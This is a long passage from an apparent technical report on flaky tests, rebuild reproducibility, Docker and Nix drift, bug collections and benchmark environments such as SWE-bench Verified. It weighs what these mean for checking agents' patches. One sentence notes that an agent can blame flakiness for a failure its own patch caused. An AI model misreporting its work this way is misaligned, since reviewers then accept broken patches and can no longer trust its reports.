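More troubling, fewer than half of these known flaky tests both passed and failed, even with the two sets of runs combined. The failure rates in the original study imply that about 110 runs should expose roughly 80% of such tests, so the rarity of failures alone does not explain this well. Most of the tests whose flakiness did not reproduce gave the same verdict in all 100 runs. The sample may be unrepresentative, since the researchers could run only 137 of 952 candidates under both conditions. Still, someone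 who had only the new results would have classed dozens of flaky tests as stable.

### Changes that take months

Rerun experiments do all their runs within a short period. Gruber and colleagues took every project as it stood on one day in August 2020 and finished all 400 runs in 484 hours, or about 20 days. A test that relies on a website that closes the following spring would pass every run in such an experiment and fail every run a year later, so it would not look flaky either time.

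Researchers who return to old code may find that they can no longer build it. Silva and colleagues wanted to use the exact versions of Python projects from earlier studies, but could not build them even with the original researchers' help, because dependencies had disappeared. They used the latest versions instead. Kim and colleagues could not go back further than Qiskit version 0.25.0, because older releases relied on tools that no longer built reliably.

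Kim and colleagues point out that extra runs make an experiment more sensitive to rare failures under the conditions it samples, but can't reveal a cause that those conditions never trigger. They kept the test order, load and processor type fixed in their own runs, so they describe their counts as lower bounds.

The flaky tests that these experiments find tend to stay flaky, however. Of the 62 flaky tests in Qiskit, 52 were flaky in more than one release. A list of known flaky tests is therefore likely to stay useful for some time after the experiment ends, though a test's absence from the list is much weaker evidence that the test is not flaky.

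### Tests written by models and agents

The projects in these experiments were mostly developed before coding agents were common. Agents now write many tests, which may be less stable than tests written by people.

*Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compared 179,732 test files from agents' pull requests with 24,941 from people's. A program searched the code for common causes of flakiness, such as random numbers, fixed waits, network calls and file access. The resulting "candidate rate" was 0.435 for agents and 0.301 for people. Agents' tests used file access and random or time-dependent functions more often than people's, but used fixed waits slightly less often.

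These numbers are weak evidence that agents write flakier tests. The study's design included a second stage that would run 1,000 candidates from each group 100 times, but the paper reports no results from it and no confirmed flaky test in either group. The paper also defines the candidate rate inconsistently, in one place as the share of tests with a suspicious pattern and in another as the number of such patterns in a file. Under the second definition, a file with more test code would score higher even if each test were equally safe. That may matter because the program recognised assertions (the statements that check a result) in 16% of the agents' files and only 7% of the people's. Many of the patterns are also harmless. For example, a test that opens its own temporary file will usually behave the same way every time.

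For *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests*, Berndt, Bach and colleagues (2026) asked two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, to extend the existing test files of four database systems. They then ran each generated test that compiled, and each existing test, 30 times in clean containers.

| Database | Flaky among existing tests | Flaky among generated tests that passed (both models) |
|---|---|---|
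| SAP HANA | 13 of 19,947 (0.07%) | 11 of 3,451 (0.32%) |
| MySQL | 13 of 2,127 (0.61%) | 5 of 1,110 (0.45%) |
| SQLite | 0 of 388,282 | 10 of 179,050 (0.006%) |
| DuckDB | 0 of 236,185 | 89 of 158,385 (0.06%) |

The generated tests were flakier than the existing ones in three of the four systems, but the rates were low in all four. The comparison somewhat favors the existing suites, because maintainers had years to repair or delete unstable tests in them, while nobody had reviewed the generated tests.

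A database may return rows in any order unless the query contains the instruction ORDER BY. In 72 of the 115 flaky tests, all of them for DuckDB, the failures occurred because the model left out this instruction but still listed the expected rows in a fixed order. One such test combined two single-row results and failed whenever the rows came back in the opposite order.

With only 30 runs, the experiment would have missed about three quarters of the tests that fail 1% of the time. The models also wrote each file in a single step and never ran it. Current agents can run their tests before submitting them, which should remove some of the worst cases but few of the rare failures.

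Berndt and colleagues also tested whether the models would copy flakiness from the code they were shown. They added a coin flip to the existing C++ tests, so that each failed half the time, and asked for new tests as before. GPT-4o copied the coin flip into 69% of its new tests for SAP HANA and 42% of those for MySQL, and Mistral Large copied it into 78% and 58%. The researchers suspect that the models relied more on the examples for SAP HANA because its source code is private and was not in their training data. The models had also copied flakiness in the main experiment, where the existing tests were unaltered. Nine of the 11 flaky tests they wrote for SAP HANA came from one file, where they had reused a function that increases a counter and never resets it. That function was already making the existing tests flaky.

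## What test records and developer surveys show

Rerun experiments use copies of projects that nobody is using at the time. Records from everyday development cover far more runs and also show how people respond to failures. Most of these records come from continuous integration, a service that builds a project and runs its tests whenever someone changes the code. Developers mostly rerun failures, so the records' main weakness is that they contain little about tests that passed but would have failed on a second run.

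### Three rates from Google

Micco (2016) reported in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* that 1.5% of test runs gave a flaky result, almost 16% of tests had some flakiness, and about 84% of changes from pass to fail involved a flaky test. Micco (2017) gave the same rates in *The State of Continuous Integration Testing @Google* for 4.2 million tests, each run about 35 times a day.

The rates differ because they measure different things. A test that runs hundreds of times needs only one flaky result to count as flaky, so the share of flaky tests is higher than the share of flaky runs. The 84% covers only changes from pass to fail. When a real bug breaks a stable test, it causes one such change, because the test keeps failing until someone fixes the bug, whereas a flaky test can pass again without a fix and fail the next day, which adds another change.

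A made-up example gives roughly the same three numbers. Suppose 160 of 1,000 tests (16%) each fail one run in ten at random, and the suite runs 100 times. Flaky failures then make up 1.6% of individual test runs, and the flaky tests go from pass to fail about 1,430 times. If real bugs break 270 of the other tests once each, flaky tests account for 84% of the changes from pass to fail.

The share of flaky tests also depends on how long the tests are observed. Listfield (2017) reported in *Where do our flaky tests come from?* that about 63,000 of Google's 4.2 million tests had a flaky run in one week. That is 1.5%, about a tenth of Micco's 16%. Micco did not give a period, and a longer one could explain the gap. But the weekly count is hard to reconcile with the finding that 1.5% of all runs are flaky. If all tests ran equally often, 1.5% of tests could produce that rate only by being flaky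 on every run. Flaky tests may run more often than others, or the two engineers may have counted differently, but the figures are rough in either case.

The 84% figure is not a good estimate of how often flakiness is to blame when an agent's patch makes a passing test fail. It comes from code that had already been tested before submission, and that testing had presumably caught many of the real bugs. An agent's new patch may not have been tested this way, so a new failure is more likely to be real. The figure also counts every change that involved a flaky test, and some of those failures may have been genuine.

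Listfield found that flakiness rose steeply with test size. Over one week, 0.5% of small tests, 1.6% of medium tests and 14% of large tests had a flaky run. Most of the tests he studied were hermetic, so cutting tests off from undeclared inputs evidently doesn't make them all stable.

Builds at Google can mislead in the opposite way, by failing repeatedly for no lasting reason. Google's build system stores and reuses results on the assumption that the same version of the code always gives the same output. *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* (Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues, 2025) describes a compiler that occasionally produces a bad file without reporting an error. The system stores the file, and later builds that reuse it fail at the next step. Immediate reruns fail too, but the problem can vanish when the stored copy expires or the build moves to another data centre.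 Because its tools sometimes identify the wrong change as the cause, Google automatically reverts a change only if it appears to have broken at least ten tests or builds.

### Few flaky tests, many affected builds

Microsoft's records show that the number of flaky tests in a project is a poor guide to how many of its failing builds they affect. Lam, Godefroid and colleagues (2019), in *Root Causing Flaky Tests in a Large-Scale Industrial Setting*, followed five projects for 30 days and classed 4.6% of the tests as flaky. Flaky failures appeared in 14% of failing builds in a project with 2,165 flaky tests, and in 52% in a project with only 125. In the first project, a single change had made many tests flaky for a few builds, until someone fixed it.

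Each of these tests had failed and then passed on a retry in Microsoft's system, but when the researchers ran the tests 100 times on a local machine, 86% did not prove flaky. The most obvious explanation is a difference in code or machine configuration. Lam, Muşlu and colleagues (2020) ruled this out in *A Study on the Lifecycle of Flaky Tests* by running 637 known flaky tests 500 times each with the original code version and machine configuration. Only 119 (19%) both passed and failed. A test that fails once in 200 runs would have had about a 92% chance of failing at least once in those 500 runs, so most of the others either fail very rarely or depend on conditions that the reruns did not recreate, such as competition from other jobs.

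Records from the cloud software project OpenStack also suggest that a test's flakiness depends partly on its surroundings. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 649 OpenStack projects and found 1,105 tests that were flaky in some projects and stable in others. A benchmark maker therefore can't assume that a test will be as reliable in one project's setup as it was in another's.

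### Causes read from developers' fixes

Luo and colleagues (2014) produced the best-known ranking of causes by reading 201 commits (saved code changes) that fixed flaky tests in 51 Apache Software Foundation projects. Problems with waiting were the most common cause, followed by concurrency (faults between threads, such as the shared counter described earlier).

Lam and colleagues (2020) sorted the fixes for 134 flaky tests at Microsoft into the same categories. *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System* (Berndt, Bach and Baltes, 2026) covers 559 reports of fixed flakiness in SAP HANA between 2023 and 2025. Three language models assigned the causes by majority vote, and their labels agreed reasonably well, though far from perfectly, with human ones.

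| Cause | Apache projects | Microsoft | SAP HANA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 45% | 78% | 9% |
| Concurrency | 20% | 8% | 23% |
| Test order or leftover state | 12% | 0% | 8% |
| Network | 6% | 14% | under 1% |
| Randomness | 2% | 5% | 1% |

The Apache column excludes the one-fifth of commits that Luo and colleagues could not classify. A fix at Microsoft could count under several causes. The SAP HANA data have a separate category for tests that exceed a time limit. It contains 16% of reports, some of which another study might have put under waiting.

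All three rankings look quite different from those in rerun experiments, where order dependence was the most common cause in Python. One reason is that shuffling the tests reveals order problems that may never appear in normal use. Microsoft always runs a module's tests in alphabetical order, which probably explains the zero in the table. The unit of counting also differs, since a single commit can repair a dozen tests that a rerun experiment would count separately. The projects differ too, since the Apache ones were mostly in Java.

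Fixes also cover only the failures that someone noticed, understood and thought worth repairing. If a download fails and the next attempt works, there may be nothing to commit. A commit described as fixing a flaky test may also not fix it. Lam and colleagues varied the length of the wait in five tests that developers had tried to fix by lengthening it, and for some of the tests this made no difference to the failure rate. A ranking based on fixes therefore reflects what developers believed they were repairing, unlike one based on reruns, which reflects the failures that the experimenters' conditions could provoke.

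### Builds that developers ran again

The two largest public records of repeated builds come from services that let developers restart a build by hand. *Empirical Study of Restarted and Flaky Builds on Travis CI* (Durieux, Le Goues and colleagues, 2020) examined 3.3 million builds over about ten weeks in 2019. Developers restarted 1.72% of them, and 46.77% of the restarted builds went from failing to passing. About 55% of restarts passed when tests had failed, compared with more than 78% when the service had failed to install a dependency.

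About 9,700 of the restarted builds had passed the first time, and about 93% of these passed again. Some of the others may have been cancelled rather than failed. These results are some of the few available on rerunning builds that passed. They suggest that a build can also pass by chance, but it would be rash to generalize from them because the researchers could not find out why developers restarted these builds.

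Ge and Zhang (2026), in *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, collected 4.9 million builds from 1,960 Java projects between September 2023 and August 2024. GitHub recorded 3.2% of them as reruns, but two thirds of these were builds from first-time contributors, which GitHub holds until a maintainer approves them and then records as reruns. Excluding these left 52,610 reruns, or about 1.1% of builds. Of these, 67.73% were flaky, meaning that at least one job (a separate part of the build) both succeeded and failed. The Travis CI figure is lower partly because it is based on the result of the whole build and its total includes restarts of passing builds.

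Developers rerun the failures they suspect are flaky, so the flaky share should be higher among these than among failures that nobody reran. Neither percentage therefore applies to failing builds in general.

Flaky tests accounted for 65% of the flaky failures in Ge and Zhang's data, network problems for 16%, and trouble obtaining dependencies for 6%. Another 5% came from settings outside the project's files. Ge and Zhang read 35 of these cases, and in 16 the build had failed because the pull request broke a project rule, for example by lacking a label, and passed once someone complied. These builds counted as flaky because the code had not changed, but their failures were not random. When an agent's failed check passes on a rerun, the reason may likewise be that someone changed something other than the code.

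About 29% of the flaky builds needed more than one rerun before the result changed, and a few needed 20. For a smaller set of projects, Ge and Zhang reran failed jobs up to ten times. They then read the logs of 50 jobs that had failed every time and still judged four to be flaky.

### What developers report

In a 2022 survey that Parry and Kapfhammer cite, 56% of respondents said they encountered flaky tests at least monthly. In a 2019 study by Lam and colleagues, 58 Microsoft developers ranked flaky tests second among ten reasons for slow software deployments.

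Reproducing the failure is one of the main difficulties. In the 2020 study, Lam and colleagues looked at four tests that had become flaky again after a supposed fix. The developers could rarely make such tests fail on their own machines or on servers. They often guessed at a fix and waited to see whether the failure returned, or added logging, hoping to learn more next time.

Someone who investigates several flaky failures and finds nothing will be less inclined to investigate the next one, which helps explain why people ignore them. Micco wrote in his 2016 article that developers sometimes dismissed a failure as flaky and later found that their code had caused it. When a reader asked that year how often flaky tests pointed to real bugs, he replied that Google did not keep an accurate count.

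### Real bugs among the flaky failures

The most direct attempt to measure this problem is *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023). The researchers collected 10,000 consecutive builds of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, from one Linux test system over nine months in 2022. When a test fails, the system reruns it up to five times. If any rerun passes, the system labels the failure flaky and lets the build continue. If all five fail, it blocks the build. The researchers counted these repeated failures as signs of real faults.

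By this definition there were 1.83 million flaky failures and 17,171 real ones, a ratio of more than 100 to 1. Haben and colleagues trained a program to filter out the flaky failures based on the words in each test's source code. They trained it on the first 8,000 builds and tried it on the failures in the last 2,000.

It called 1,768 of the 2,320 real failures flaky, so a team that trusted it would have dismissed 76.2% of them. It still did very well by the usual measures. When it called a failure flaky, it was right 99.2% of the time, and it recognised 98.9% of the flaky failures. The 99.2% is misleading because real failures are so rare. A program that called every failure flaky would have been right 98.9% of the time and caught no bugs.

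Most of these mistakes, 1,305 cases (56.2% of the real failures), were ordinary prediction errors on tests with no record of flakiness in the earlier builds. The other 463 (20%) are more troubling because those tests had been flaky before. A team that dismissed every failure from a list of known flaky tests would have ignored these real failures even if the list was perfectly accurate.

Over the whole nine months, 897 of the 2,343 tests that signalled a real fault (38.3%) were flaky in at least one other build. In 1,766 (73%) of the 2,415 builds with a real failure, only such tests signalled the fault, so Chromium would have received no warning in those builds if it had deleted or ignored every test that was ever flaky. A team acting at the time would have lost somewhat fewer warnings if some of the tests became flaky only later.

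Haben and colleagues then trained the program on individual failures instead of on tests, and tried adding each run's duration and the test's recent flakiness as inputs. The table shows the results of applying their reported rates to the same 219,823 failures.

| Version of the program | Real failures it kept, of 2,320 | Flaky failures it wrongly called real |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on tests | 552 | 2,435 |
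| Trained on failures | about 1,850 | about 18,900 |
| Trained on failures, with duration and record | about 1,340 | about 2,800 |

The last version keeps more than twice as many real failures as the first and raises only slightly more false alarms, but it still dismisses 42% of real failures. The middle version dismisses only 20%, but it raises about ten false alarms for every real failure. The researchers concluded that none of the versions was good enough for Chromium to use.

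The weakest part of the study is its definition of a real fault. It counted a fault when a test failed six times in a row, without confirming that there was a bug. Some flaky tests can fail that many times by chance or because of a fault in the machine. The study recorded 1.83 million flaky failures. If the reruns had all failed in 1% of flaky cases, they would have produced about 18,500 apparent faults, more than the study counted in total. The researchers acknowledge that some of their faults may be flaky failures, which would inflate the share of faults that flaky tests seemed to catch.

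The opposite error can occur when a real bug makes a test fail only some of the time. A test that fails half the time has only a 1.6% chance of failing six times in a row, so both Chromium's system and the study would nearly always label the bug flaky. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, and it isn't clear whether they are too high or too low.

Other evidence supports the finding that flaky tests catch real bugs. In Luo and colleagues' sample, 23% of the fixes changed the program under test, sometimes along with the test, and at Microsoft 12% did. At SAP, 6% of the reports traced the flakiness to a defect in the database. Developers may have made some of the program changes just to make testing easier, but that seems unlikely to explain all of them. Lam and colleagues (2019) also cite a study in which software released after developers ignored flaky failures crashed much more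 often than software whose builds had none.

This creates a problem for anyone who checks agents' patches. Removing every test that has ever been flaky prevents false rejections, but it may also remove the only test that would have caught a bad patch. If the tests are kept and a pass on any retry is accepted, intermittent bugs can get through, and an agent, like a person, can blame flakiness for a failure its own change caused.

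A better approach is to compare each failure with the test's record. If a test normally fails once in 100 runs and now fails six times in a row, chance is an extremely poor explanation. According to Micco, Google has a tool that detects when a test's level of flakiness changes and tries to find the code change responsible. A broken machine could also cause six failures in a row, so this comparison needs a control, like the reference-patch runs described earlier. Running the unpatched code on the same machine can provide one.

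## Studies that rebuild software and compare the results

The evidence so far has mostly been about tests, but a difference in the build can also make a rerun fail. Some researchers have measured how often builds differ by building software twice and comparing the results. Others have tried to rebuild software that had built successfully a year or more earlier, which shows how often environment drift breaks builds.

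*Reproducible Builds* (Lamb and Zacchiroli, 2021) defines a reproducible build as one whose output is identical in any environment, as long as the versions of the source code and of everything needed to build it stay the same. This is stricter than the definition given earlier, which assumed the same environment each time.

The main purpose of reproducible builds is security. Most people run programs that someone else built, so reading the source code doesn't protect them from an attacker who tampers with the build. Attackers did this to SolarWinds, inserting malicious code into its Orion software at build time. The breach became public in December 2020 and reached several branches of the US government. If a build is reproducible, several independent parties can build the program and publish the hash of the result. Users can then reject a download whose hash differs, so an attacker would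 have to compromise many builders instead of one.

### Why identical source gives different programs

Lamb and Zacchiroli divide the causes into two classes. A build may be affected by details of its environment that should not matter, or it may behave randomly even when the environment is the same. Most of the following examples are theirs, but those about locale and core counts come from a 2026 talk by Matthew Suozzo, who works on open-source security at Google.

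- **Timestamps.** These are by far the most common cause. A C program can include the date on which someone compiled it, and archive formats such as .zip store a time for every file.
- **File paths.** Compilers often record where the source code was, so a build in one person's home folder differs from a build in another's.
- **File order.** Operating systems don't guarantee the order in which they list the files in a folder. The PDF library PikePDF combined its source files in whatever order it received them.
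- **Parallelism.** A build that runs several jobs at once may record their results in the order they finish. Some builds also adjust themselves to the number of processor cores, so a different machine can give a different result.
- **Locale.** A computer's language and region settings affect alphabetical order. If a build sorts its files before combining them, two machines may sort them differently.
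- **Random values.** Some builds generate a random key or identifier. Others save the contents of a data structure with no defined order, or of memory that nobody has cleared.

For example, suppose a build script writes a list of a program's source files, with the time at the top:

```python
import os, time

with open("manifest.txt", "w") as out:
    out.write(f"Built at {int(time.time())}\n")
    for name in os.listdir("src"):
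        out.write(name + "\n")
```

The time changes on every build, and the order of the files may change between machines. Two small edits repair both faults:

```python
import os

with open("manifest.txt", "w") as out:
    out.write(f"Built at {os.environ['SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH']}\n")
    for name in sorted(os.listdir("src")):
        out.write(name + "\n")
```

The Reproducible Builds project, a non-profit initiative, proposed the SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH setting as a standard way to give build tools a fixed date, usually the date of the last change to the source code. Python's `sorted` function ignores the locale, so the order is now the same everywhere.

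### Debian and Nix

Debian, a large Linux distribution, looks for these faults by building every package twice in environments that differ as much as possible. For the second build, its test system sets the clock 18 months ahead, reverses the order in which files are listed, and changes the machine's name, language and kernel, among more than 30 variations. By 2021, over 95% of the more than 30,000 packages in Debian's development branch were reproducible.

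The double builds also uncovered ordinary bugs. Building the genome viewer GBrowse gave different output each time because the build generated a secret key. Debian builds a package once and sends the result to everyone, so all GBrowse users had the same key. The fix was to generate the key at installation.

In May 2026 Debian barred new packages from "testing", the collection that becomes the next stable release, unless it could reproduce them (Gevers, 2026, *bits from the release team*). The rule also blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Maintainers can ask for an exception.

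The new rule relies on a less demanding test than the double build. When Debian builds a package, it saves a file that lists the exact version of every build dependency. The test recreates the original environment from this file, rebuilds the package and compares the result with the one Debian distributes. In a follow-up message, Gevers acknowledged that some people call this the easy case, but argued that it is the one that matters to users. A package could pass this test and still depend on a detail that the two environments share.

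Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reports a success rate of over 98% for all architectures, with 23,728 packages reproduced. That count may cover only the packages that Debian labels "all", which contain no processor-specific code.

The largest historical study covers Nix, a package manager that builds each package in a sandbox containing only its declared dependencies. For *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025), Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann took 17 snapshots of the Nix package collection dated between July 2017 and April 2023. In 2024 they ran 709,816 package builds from these snapshots and compared the results with the stored originals. More than 99% of the packages in every snapshot still built. The share that was bit-for-bit identical ranged from 69% to 91% and tended to rise over time, apart from a sharp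 fall in June 2020.

An update to pip, the standard installer for Python packages, caused that fall. It changed how pip compiled Python files, and the share of identical Python packages dropped by almost 90 percentage points to 6%. By April 2023 the share had risen to 98%. The share for Haskell packages stayed at around 60% throughout.

Malka and colleagues searched the mismatched packages for four common causes. They found build dates in 14.8%, and environment variables, build identifiers or details of the machine in a few percent more. Together the four explained less than 20% of the mismatches. Repairs were often accidental. Of 100 changes that had made a package reproducible, 93 did not mention reproducibility, and 76 were routine version updates.

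The 99% figure for builds that still worked covers only packages whose original output was stored in Nix's own archive, and the researchers took each package's source code and dependencies from that archive too. The result shows that old software builds reliably when someone has kept everything it needs, but not that those things are still available anywhere else.

Some projects do even better by controlling their tools closely. According to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026), Andrew Ayer independently checked more than 2,672 builds of the tools for the Go language, and all matched. Go programs that call C code lose this advantage because the C compiler on each machine becomes part of the build.

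### What OSS Rebuild accepts as the same

Unlike Debian and Nix, which build their own packages under common rules, PyPI and similar collections distribute packages that developers have built themselves, sometimes on their own laptops. Google's OSS Rebuild project, announced in July 2025 (Suozzo 2025, *Introducing OSS Rebuild*), tries to reproduce such packages without the developers' help. It works out the likely source version and build instructions from a package's published information, builds the package and compares the result with the published copy. If they match, it publishes a signed statement that includes the instructions, so that anyone can repeat the build. The project covers only the most popular packages, according to its own page (Google, *OSS Rebuild*).

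Before comparing the two copies, OSS Rebuild removes differences in details such as the archive's file order, timestamps, permissions and compression, so the copies don't have to start out identical.

Dietrich and White (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, measured how much difference such allowances make. They selected 10,449 releases of popular Python packages without compiled components and tried to rebuild each with OSS Rebuild and with Macaron, a similar tool from Oracle. They first looked for exact matches, then compared the packages again with their own tool, daleq4py. It ignores comments and formatting in the code, the name and version of any standard build tool, and the location of licence files, but still requires the Python code itself to match.

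| | OSS Rebuild | Macaron |
|---|---|---|
| Releases rebuilt, of 10,449 | 5,908 (56.5%) | 7,106 (68.0%) |
| Exact matches, of those rebuilt | 1,131 (19.1%) | 1,092 (15.4%) |
| Equivalent according to daleq4py, of rebuilds with matching source | 4,374 of 5,541 (78.9%) | 3,588 of 5,960 (60.2%) |

The 78.9% is the acceptance rate of daleq4py, which uses different rules from OSS Rebuild, and it covers only the releases that OSS Rebuild could build. Daleq4py accepted rebuilds of about 42% of all 10,449 releases. Google lets people supply build instructions by hand when the automation fails, so OSS Rebuild may eventually be able to reproduce a larger share.

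Macaron could not identify or reach the source code in 42% of its failed rebuilds. OSS Rebuild could not select a published package for comparison in 29% of its failures, could not find or reach the right version of the source in 25%, and finished the build without producing the expected file in 23%. Most of the failed rebuilds had little to do with timestamps or file order.

A rebuild can also succeed on the wrong source. When rebuilding version 1.5.2 of the library freezegun, Macaron used the official build record to find the commit that had started the release process. The project had updated its version number only in a later commit, so Macaron produced version 1.5.1, an error that checking only whether the build had finished would have missed.

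### What a match proves

Matching independent builds are strong evidence that the program came from the stated source code and build tools, because an attacker who tampered with only one build would have caused a mismatch. But a match is not evidence that the source code is safe or correct.

The backdoor that attackers placed in the compression software xz, discovered in 2024, is the best-known example of malicious code that repeating a build does not reveal. Suozzo points out that the compromised Debian package was fully reproducible. The malicious code was in the source archive that Debian had used, so anyone who repeated the build got the same backdoor. His team now also records what happens during a build. The xz build read a test file even though the tests were switched off, which earlier builds had never done.

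The same limit applies to honest mistakes. If an agent's fix is wrong, a reproducible build produces the same wrong program every time. A match also doesn't show that the tests are stable. Two identical copies of a program with a race condition may still run their threads in a different order each time. In the example of the colleague whose rerun failed, matching programs would rule out a difference in the build but leave the other four explanations.

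A mismatch doesn't prove much either, because many differences have no effect on what the program does. In a Python package, even a harmless change to one file causes a second difference, because the package contains a list of its files' hashes. If a security team treated every rebuild that wasn't identical as an alarm, it would have to investigate about four in five of OSS Rebuild's results. Dietrich and White warn that engineers start to ignore a tool that raises so many false alarms, much as developers learn to ignore flaky tests.

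A comparison can also ignore too much and hide a real attack. Dietrich and White designed their rules to discard only information that can't affect behaviour, but they checked this by careful review, not formal proof. Some differences do matter, such as the one in GBrowse's secret key.

### Docker images rebuilt from their recipes

Much of the grading of agents' code takes place in Docker containers. Only a stored Docker image guarantees that the environment will stay the same, though people often assume that using Docker is enough. A Dockerfile, the recipe for an image, usually includes steps that download packages from the internet, so rebuilding the image may produce a different environment.

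*It's Not Just Timestamps* (Solarin, 2026) looked at differences that appear as soon as software is rebuilt. The study sampled 2,000 fairly active GitHub repositories, found 1,123 (56.1%) with a Dockerfile that built, and built each of these twice on the same platform. Only 30 pairs of images (2.7%) were identical. Setting all timestamps to the date of the source code made another 209 pairs match, but 884 (78.7%) still differed. The remaining differences included system logs, in 43% of the comparisons that Solarin examined, and caches or databases, in 37%. Few of these differences are likely to change a test result.

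In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) repeated 5,298 Docker builds that had all produced an image between July and October 2023. Less than two years later, only 3,836 (72%) still worked. Missing base images, the ready-made images on which a Dockerfile builds, accounted for just 43 of the failures.

For 1,116 of the builds that worked, the researchers could compare the new image with the original. Only four had identical contents in every file. They could list the installed packages in 1,096 pairs, and these lists matter more for testing, because a new version of a library can behave differently:

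| What stayed the same | Images |
|---|---|
| Exact version of every package | 70 (6.4%) |
| Major and minor version of every package (such as 3.2) | 271 (24.7%) |
| Major version of every package (such as 3) | 406 (37.0%) |
| The set of packages, whatever their versions | 573 (52.3%) |

The figures suggest that someone who rebuilds an environment from a two-year-old Dockerfile will probably test against different libraries, and the build output may contain no warning of this.

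Malka and colleagues found that recommended Dockerfile practices, including the usual advice to specify exact versions, explained only about 5% of the variation in whether an image still built and 12% of the variation in how many packages changed version. The expert-maintained Dockerfiles for Docker's official images did better, with 106 of 121 (88%) still building.

One reason for the weak effect may be that partial pinning leaves a lot free to change. Solarin gives an example of a repaired Dockerfile that identifies its base image by hash, installs exactly version 3.0.0 of the web framework Flask and sets a fixed date. Two builds of it gave identical images, but the Dockerfile doesn't fix the versions of several other packages that Flask needs. Those versions will normally be the same for builds within the same hour but may differ for builds a year apart.

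Over 99% of Nix packages still built after as long as seven years. The Docker results differ partly because the Nix builds took their inputs from an archive, while the Docker builds had to find theirs on the internet.

### Collections of old bugs

Storing the image works only if it contains everything the tests need. *BugSwarm* (2019) collected real bugs and their fixes, packed each bug into its own Docker image and described the results as "durably reproducible". *Critical Review of BugSwarm for Fault Localization and Program Repair* (2019) pointed out that the images left out the libraries the projects depended on.

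For *On the Reproducibility of Software Defect Datasets*, Zhu and Rubio-González (2023) ran 1,795 of BugSwarm's Java bugs about every 12 days for 13 months. A bug counted as broken if the faulty version no longer failed as it originally had, or if the fixed version no longer passed. At least once during the study, 1,124 bugs (62.6%) broke, and 275 broke more than once. All of the bugs had given consistent results in five runs when BugSwarm's makers added them to the collection.

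The researchers identified 11 causes and wrote patches for ten of them. The patches repaired 1,055 of the broken bugs. About 44% of the repairs dealt with libraries that the build had to download. Others changed the version of Java or of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections.

To prevent this, the researchers managed to save the downloaded libraries inside the images for 1,700 bugs, which made the images only 5.1% larger on average. Of these bugs, 1,257 then ran without an internet connection, and at least 95% of them remained reproducible over the next eight months. The other 443 presumably needed the network for something besides those libraries.

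Zhu and Rubio-González also compared BugSwarm with four other collections of Java bugs in July 2022, judging each by its makers' own standard.

| Collection | Bugs | Still reproducible | What its makers had done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J | 864 | 96.9% | Chose bugs by hand; kept libraries on their own server |
| BugSwarm | 1,795 | 69.0% | Ran each bug five times; stored a Docker image |
| Bears | 251 | 54.6% | Ran each bug twice |
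| GrowingBugs | 570 | 29.8% | Used Defects4J's server but did not add new libraries to it |
| Bugs.jar | 1,158 | 26.6% | Ran each bug ten times |

Bugs.jar had the most repeated runs at the start but the worst result. Repeated runs can screen out flaky tests, but they don't protect against a library disappearing three years later. The researchers ran each collection three times and saw no major differences between the runs, so flakiness explains little of the damage.

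The comparison is somewhat unfair to Bugs.jar and Bears. Neither specifies a version of Java, so the researchers used Java 8, even though some of the bugs came from projects that used older versions. Some of those failures are therefore due more to poor documentation than to drift.

If a check built on such a collection breaks, the most likely result is false rejection, since even the known correct fix no longer passes. False acceptance is also possible. Zhu and Rubio-González inspected 18 bugs whose faulty version still failed, but not in the expected way. In ten, a test that should have failed on the faulty code no longer did, so a repair that ignored that part of the problem would still have passed that test.

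### Drift in agent benchmarks

Benchmarks for agents rely on the same kinds of old code and downloaded libraries. The research group Epoch AI runs only 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, because the other 16 don't run reliably on its systems. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, typical problems are tests that need network access, which Epoch AI blocks to prevent cheating, and projects that are incompatible with the listed versions of their dependencies.

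Models on the benchmark's official leaderboard had solved 11 of the 16 excluded tasks, so most of these tasks can evidently be solved but fail in some environments. Other organisations have excluded different numbers. OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, though Anthropic later repaired its set-up and used all 500.

These exclusions probably have little effect on scores. Epoch AI calculated that leaving out its 16 tasks would change GPT-5 Mini's leaderboard score from 59.9% to 59.8%. The largest possible effect is 3.2 percentage points, for a model that solved all the other tasks and none of these. A difference that large could reverse the ranking of two closely matched models if their developers tested them on different sets of tasks.

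Drift is harder to avoid when a task takes place on the internet. OSWorld tests whether agents can operate a desktop computer, and some of its tasks use live websites. Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues reported in 2025 that changes to those websites had broken some of the benchmark's checkers. A checker that looks for a particular part of a page may reject correct work after the site is redesigned. Pinning the container doesn't prevent this, because the website is outside the container.

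## How builds and tests are sealed off from outside change

The old software that survived best in these studies had its inputs stored somewhere safe. Hermetic practice extends that idea, so that a build or test can use only the inputs that someone has declared. Bazel's *Hermeticity*, part of the manual for a build tool that came out of Google, names two requirements: isolating the build from the machine it runs on, and identifying each input exactly. In practice this takes five steps:

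1. **Declare every input.** The list includes compilers and other tools as well as source code and libraries.
2. **Fix each input by its hash.** A name and version number are weaker, because a server can later supply a different file under the same name.
3. **Fetch everything before the build starts,** and stop if a hash doesn't match.
4. **Block the network while the build runs.**
5. **Start from a clean file system** that holds the declared inputs and little else.

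The last two steps enforce the first. If someone forgets to declare a library, an ordinary build uses whatever copy is on the machine without warning, and the next machine may have a different copy. A sealed build fails immediately, usually with an error message that points to the missing library.

### What Nix and Bazel enforce

Nix comes close to sealing builds off from outside change. According to Nix's *Building*, each build starts in a fresh temporary directory and can read only its declared inputs and their dependencies. Nix clears the environment variables and sets the home directory to `/homeless-shelter`, which doesn't exist, so that programs can't pick up a user's settings. The build has no network access beyond the machine itself. When the build ends, Nix resets the timestamps and permissions of the output files to standard values.

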